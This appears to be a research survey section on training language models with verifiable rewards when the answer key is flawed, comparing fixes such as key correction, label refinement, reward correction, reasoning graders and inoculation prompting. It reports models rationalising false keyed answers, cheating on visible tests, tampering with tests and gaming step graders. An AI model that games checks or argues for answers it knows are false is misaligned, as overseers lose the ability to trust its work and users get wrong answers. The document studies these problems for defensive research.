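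People made the corrections to the database questions in BIRD, and the two checkers disagreed on only two entries. The gains of 5.7 to 12.1 points came from those corrections and are the best evidence that repair helps.

A developer who can't check every answer in the key has to choose which to check first. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), researchers trained models on their own most common answers and then replaced some of the wrong ones with true answers. Replacing those where the true answer would change the advantages most worked best. Suppose the correct answer is 47, and eight attempts give six 47s and two 53s. If the key says 53, correcting it changes the advantage of each 53 by 3.46. If the key has a mistyped 74, which no attempt matches, correcting it changes that advantage by half as much. So errors in the key that the model also makes should be corrected first. However, the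 researchers used the true answers to select which ones to replace, and a developer with a flawed key would have to estimate how much each correction would change the advantages.

For software tasks, Zhang and colleagues mostly repaired the question rather than the tests. They added the missing requirement to the issue, just as adding "count a number once for each list it is on" to the counting problem would make 53 correct. They accepted a repair only if it passed two models' checks for giving away the solution and the task passed the whole audit again. Of 588 attempts, 184 succeeded. Only 42 of the 512 tasks in their audited training set had repaired issues, so the gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points come mainly from removing and replacing bad tasks.

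Correcting tests that accept wrong code, and so reward it, has been less successful. New tests caught a quarter of the wrong patches, but training with them brought no detectable improvement on the benchmarks. The trained models passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than models not trained on them. The benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so they could have hidden a real improvement.

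### Letting the model overrule the key

Yang and colleagues correct the key while training runs. Their method, Online Label Refinement, relies on the early spell in which true answers become more common even on wrongly keyed problems. It records the model's most common answer to each problem in every round, and after the first few rounds it replaces the keyed answer with that one if two conditions hold:

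1. The share of attempts giving the most common answer has been rising, as measured by the slope of a straight line through the past rounds.
2. The current most common answer has also been the most common one over the problem's history.

Suppose 47 is the most common answer in each of the first five rounds, appearing in four, four, five, six and six of the eight attempts. Its share rises by 7.5 percentage points a round, which is above the 5-point threshold that worked best in the experiments. Because 47 has also led in every round, it replaces 53 as the rewarded answer.

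Across shares of wrong keys from 10% to 90%, the average gain on maths benchmarks was 3.6 points with inactive wrong keys and 3.9 with active ones. On other benchmarks, it was 3.3 and 4.6 points respectively. With active wrong keys, gains ranged from 1.7 points when 30% of the keys were wrong to 6.4 when half were. When 90% were wrong, the model scored 25.1% after training, about the same as before. A larger model, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 1.2 points on maths when half the keys were active wrong keys.

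In a run with half the key wrong, more than 90% of the replacement answers were correct, but the rest can do harm. If the model usually forgets the overlap, the wrong answer, 53, can lead in every round and keep rising. The method then leaves 53 in place if the key already has it, and would replace the correct answer, 47, if the key has that instead.

Training on the majority answer with no key makes this worse. If five of eight attempts answer 53 and three answer 47, each 53 gets an advantage of 0.77 and each 47 gets −1.29. The majority grows until all eight agree. The advantages are then zero, so training does nothing to move the model off that answer. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising. In another set of runs, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems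 and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, yet their average score held steady or rose.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a reason why majority voting often works anyway. An update combines many problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. They examined 76 problems on which the majority was wrong, and the combined update still favoured the true answer on 82% of them. Wrong labels matter when their errors push in a shared direction. In a very large batch, the remaining misdirection, relative to the size of the correct update, is

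ε × (*s_e* ÷ *s_g*) × √(*ρ_e* ÷ *ρ_g*)

where ε is the share of wrong labels, *s_e* and *s_g* are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct contributions, and *ρ_e* and *ρ_g* measure how well each kind lines up across problems. Unrelated errors have a *ρ_e* of zero and cancel. If the errors are as large and as well aligned as the correct contributions, a key with 10% wrong labels leaves a misdirection a tenth the size of the correct update.

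A single stray 53 should therefore do little harm through this route, but an answer-key author who always forgets the overlap could do more. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when training revisits the same problems until their errors accumulate, and RLVR routinely revisits problems. Online Label Refinement needs to be tested on a key whose wrong answers all come from the same mistake, because a model that learns the mistake will also vote for it.

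### Adjusting the update

Another family of methods leaves the answers alone and corrects the rewards statistically. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the checker as a source of random mistakes with fixed rates. Let *a* again be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and *b* the chance that it rejects a right one. The first of their two corrections amounts to

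corrected reward = (reward − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

If both rates are 10%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. Right answers then average 1 and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The second correction needs only *b*, which a developer can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small checking model. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected certain formats. They also report that the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates error rates and removes the bias they cause.

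On the counting problem, the first correction makes things slightly worse. Because the key lists 53, that answer now earns 1.125 and 47 earns −0.125, which widens the gap between them from 1 to 1.25. With the true values for those two answers, *a* = *b* = 1, the formula would reverse the rewards, as it should, but a developer who knew those values would correct the key instead.

Zhu and Kang's results fit this. They trained models on a maths key in which half the answers were false, and gave the second correction the true error rates, which no developer would have. Neither that correction nor four other modified training methods beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark. On BIRD's real mistakes, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on the corrected entries.

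More computing power does not make up for an inaccurate checker. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, researchers added random checker errors while training two small models, and extra attempts per problem did not close the resulting gap in accuracy.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer can observe during RLVR is not, in general, enough to identify the wrong answers that the checker accepts. A rewarded answer of 53 looks the same whether the key is right or wrong. Moya and colleagues therefore add audits that reveal whether some responses are correct. In their experiments, even partial auditing reduced accepted errors and raised correctness. However, a large amount of auditing may be needed. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a trusted checker had to replace an exploitable one on every second step to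 prevent collapse, and the model still kept producing the trick.

### Grading the reasoning

None of these methods looks at the argument for 53. A reward for the reasoning does, so it could act on rationalisation directly.

Mang and colleagues trained a model to grade solutions against a rubric listing what to look for in each problem. Training with these grades cut miracle steps, the unsupported jumps to an answer, by 71% and improved accuracy on all four maths benchmarks compared with rewarding answers alone. The study's answer keys were sound, but a rubric based on a solution that left out the overlap could penalise a correct solution for subtracting it.

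Wang and colleagues trained a reward model by multiplying two scores, one for the verdict and one for how well the model's reasons matched those of human experts. The share of expert reasons that the model found rose from 25% before training to 37%, whereas rewarding verdicts alone had lowered it. Average accuracy on two benchmarks was also about 5 points higher. The method needs reasons written by people, which most answer keys lack.

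A product of this kind behaves oddly on a false entry. The reasoning scores below are invented.

| Attempt at the counting problem | Reasoning score | Matches the keyed 53 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the overlap and answers 47 | 1.0 | No | 0 |
| Subtracts the overlap, then boxes 53 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Writes "33 + 20 = 53" | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Argues that 15 should count twice | 0.1 | Yes | 0.1 |

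As intended, the rationalisation gets the lowest reward of the three attempts that match the answer key. But the true answer still gets no reward, and the attempt with the highest reward contradicts itself, much as Claude did on the triangle problem. GRPO can also undo the penalty. If only two of eight attempts reach 53, and both argue for double-counting, they each get a reward of 0.1 while the other six get zero. Their advantage is then 1.73, the same as it would be with full rewards. In that case, the reasoning score gives no protection unless it is zero.

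Yu and colleagues, who measured the causal importance of reasoning, also added rewards for reasoning that influences the answer and for reasoning from which another model can work out the answer. Both properties improved, and accuracy matched that of ordinary RLVR. Fine-tuning on a few good worked solutions beforehand also helped, in line with what Rahman and colleagues found for Llama.

This comes closest to treating rationalisation, since a model that had settled on 53 before writing anything would score low on causal importance. But it would miss borderline cases. An argument that leaves out the check for overlaps but does lead the model to 53 would score well, and so would an honest mistake. The checkers in this experiment were correct, so how well it would work with a wrong answer key is a guess.

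Any grader of reasoning makes errors of its own. One common method grades a step by the final answers of attempts that continue from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that this method credits wrong steps when the model later corrects itself and penalises right steps when later work fails. With a false key, it would also penalise "− 6", because attempts that continue from there end in 47.

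Models learn to produce what such graders reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 43% of the reward gained under a step-by-step grader disappeared when researchers reworded the responses. Among the rubric items that a weak medical judge newly credited, the share the model had not met grew from 39% to 65% during training. Stronger judges reduce this problem, but a grader that rewards plausible reasoning will always give some reward for making a false answer look plausible.

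### Telling the model why the false answer pays

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions instead of the reward. The developer tells the model to do the unwanted thing during training, then drops that instruction when using the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on programs that passed a visible test by cheating, and added to each question the request "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When the request was removed after training, the model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same programs without the request.

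*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the mechanism as explaining away. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model gives the false answer 53 a probability of 2% on the plain question, but 90% after the instruction "answer as an author who forgets overlaps would". With the instruction, the model has far less to learn from fine-tuning on 53, because the standard training loss is 0.1 rather than 3.9. The instruction already accounts for the false answer, so there is less pressure on the model to change how it counts.

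In their closest experiment to training on wrong keys, Wichers and colleagues trained a small model to praise a user who had proposed a correct answer to a problem about common divisors, then solve the problem. Because the user was always right in training, the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Telling it in training that the user was correct reduced this habit. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

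A developer could inoculate against a flawed key without knowing which entries were false, by adding a general instruction such as "give the answer that this key lists, even if it is wrong" to every question. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they used inoculation on clean data. But this instruction is an explicit request to predict the key, and the model may learn to do so whenever something in a prompt resembles the instruction.

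The method's known weakness is that models still learn the unwanted trait and a short instruction easily brings it out, as Tan and colleagues found in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tests a variant with a special marker word, misaligned behaviour on one test rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when a prompt resembled those used in training. Even prompts that negated the instruction often brought out the behaviour. A model inoculated against a flawed key might count correctly for most users but answer 53 for a teacher who mentions an answer key. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to reduce the range of prompts that bring out the trait by giving clean examples neutral or opposite instructions, but that requires knowing which examples are clean.

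Inoculation has had weaker results in reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues used it on a model that had learned to tamper with its tests. Cheating fell below 20%, but honest performance also fell early on and recovered only partly. Penalising detected cheating preserved honest performance better, and so did removing the cheating examples from the earlier fine-tuning data. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

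Another approach keeps what the model learns in its instructions, where people can edit it. In one task from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, half the questions included a hint suggesting a false answer, and the model was rewarded for giving that answer. This is a crude version of a key with systematic errors. The researchers revised the model's written instructions to earn more reward, then had another model delete any advice to follow the hint. Reliance on hints fell and true accuracy rose. The method addresses a model's tendency to predict the key instead of the correct answer, but only when the key's errors follow a rule someone can write down, which isolated errors do not.

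### Letting the model dispute the key

In ordinary RLVR, a model that derives 47 cannot object that the key is wrong. A developer could let it mark an entry as disputed and give that attempt the average reward of the others, so that objecting is neither rewarded nor penalised. Suppose two attempts give the key's answer, 53, five answer 47 and one disputes the key. Their advantages are 1.69, −0.68 and 0 respectively. Disputing the key is now better than answering 47, but matching it still gets the highest advantage.

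The same rule gives the model an excuse on hard problems where the key is correct, because disputing the key scores better than failing. The developer would have to audit disputed entries and penalise false objections, which takes less work than checking the whole key. If several attempts disputed an entry and agreed on another answer, that would be a good reason to check it first, though they could all share a mistake, as with majority voting.

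*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related approach, tested so far in two small experiments. It labels each training example with how it was evaluated, so that a model can learn how weak feedback differs from strong feedback. For example, the counting problem might be labelled "marked against an unchecked key", and users would later ask for answers to the standard of a mathematician who redoes the count.

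A developer could also ask for two answers, one that the model believes and one that it expects the key to list, and reward only the second. The model could then write 47 in the first box and 53 in the second, noting that the author probably forgot the overlap, and would not need to defend double-counting. However, the reward would not encourage the model to be honest in the first box, so the developer would still have to check some of those answers on problems whose true answers are known.
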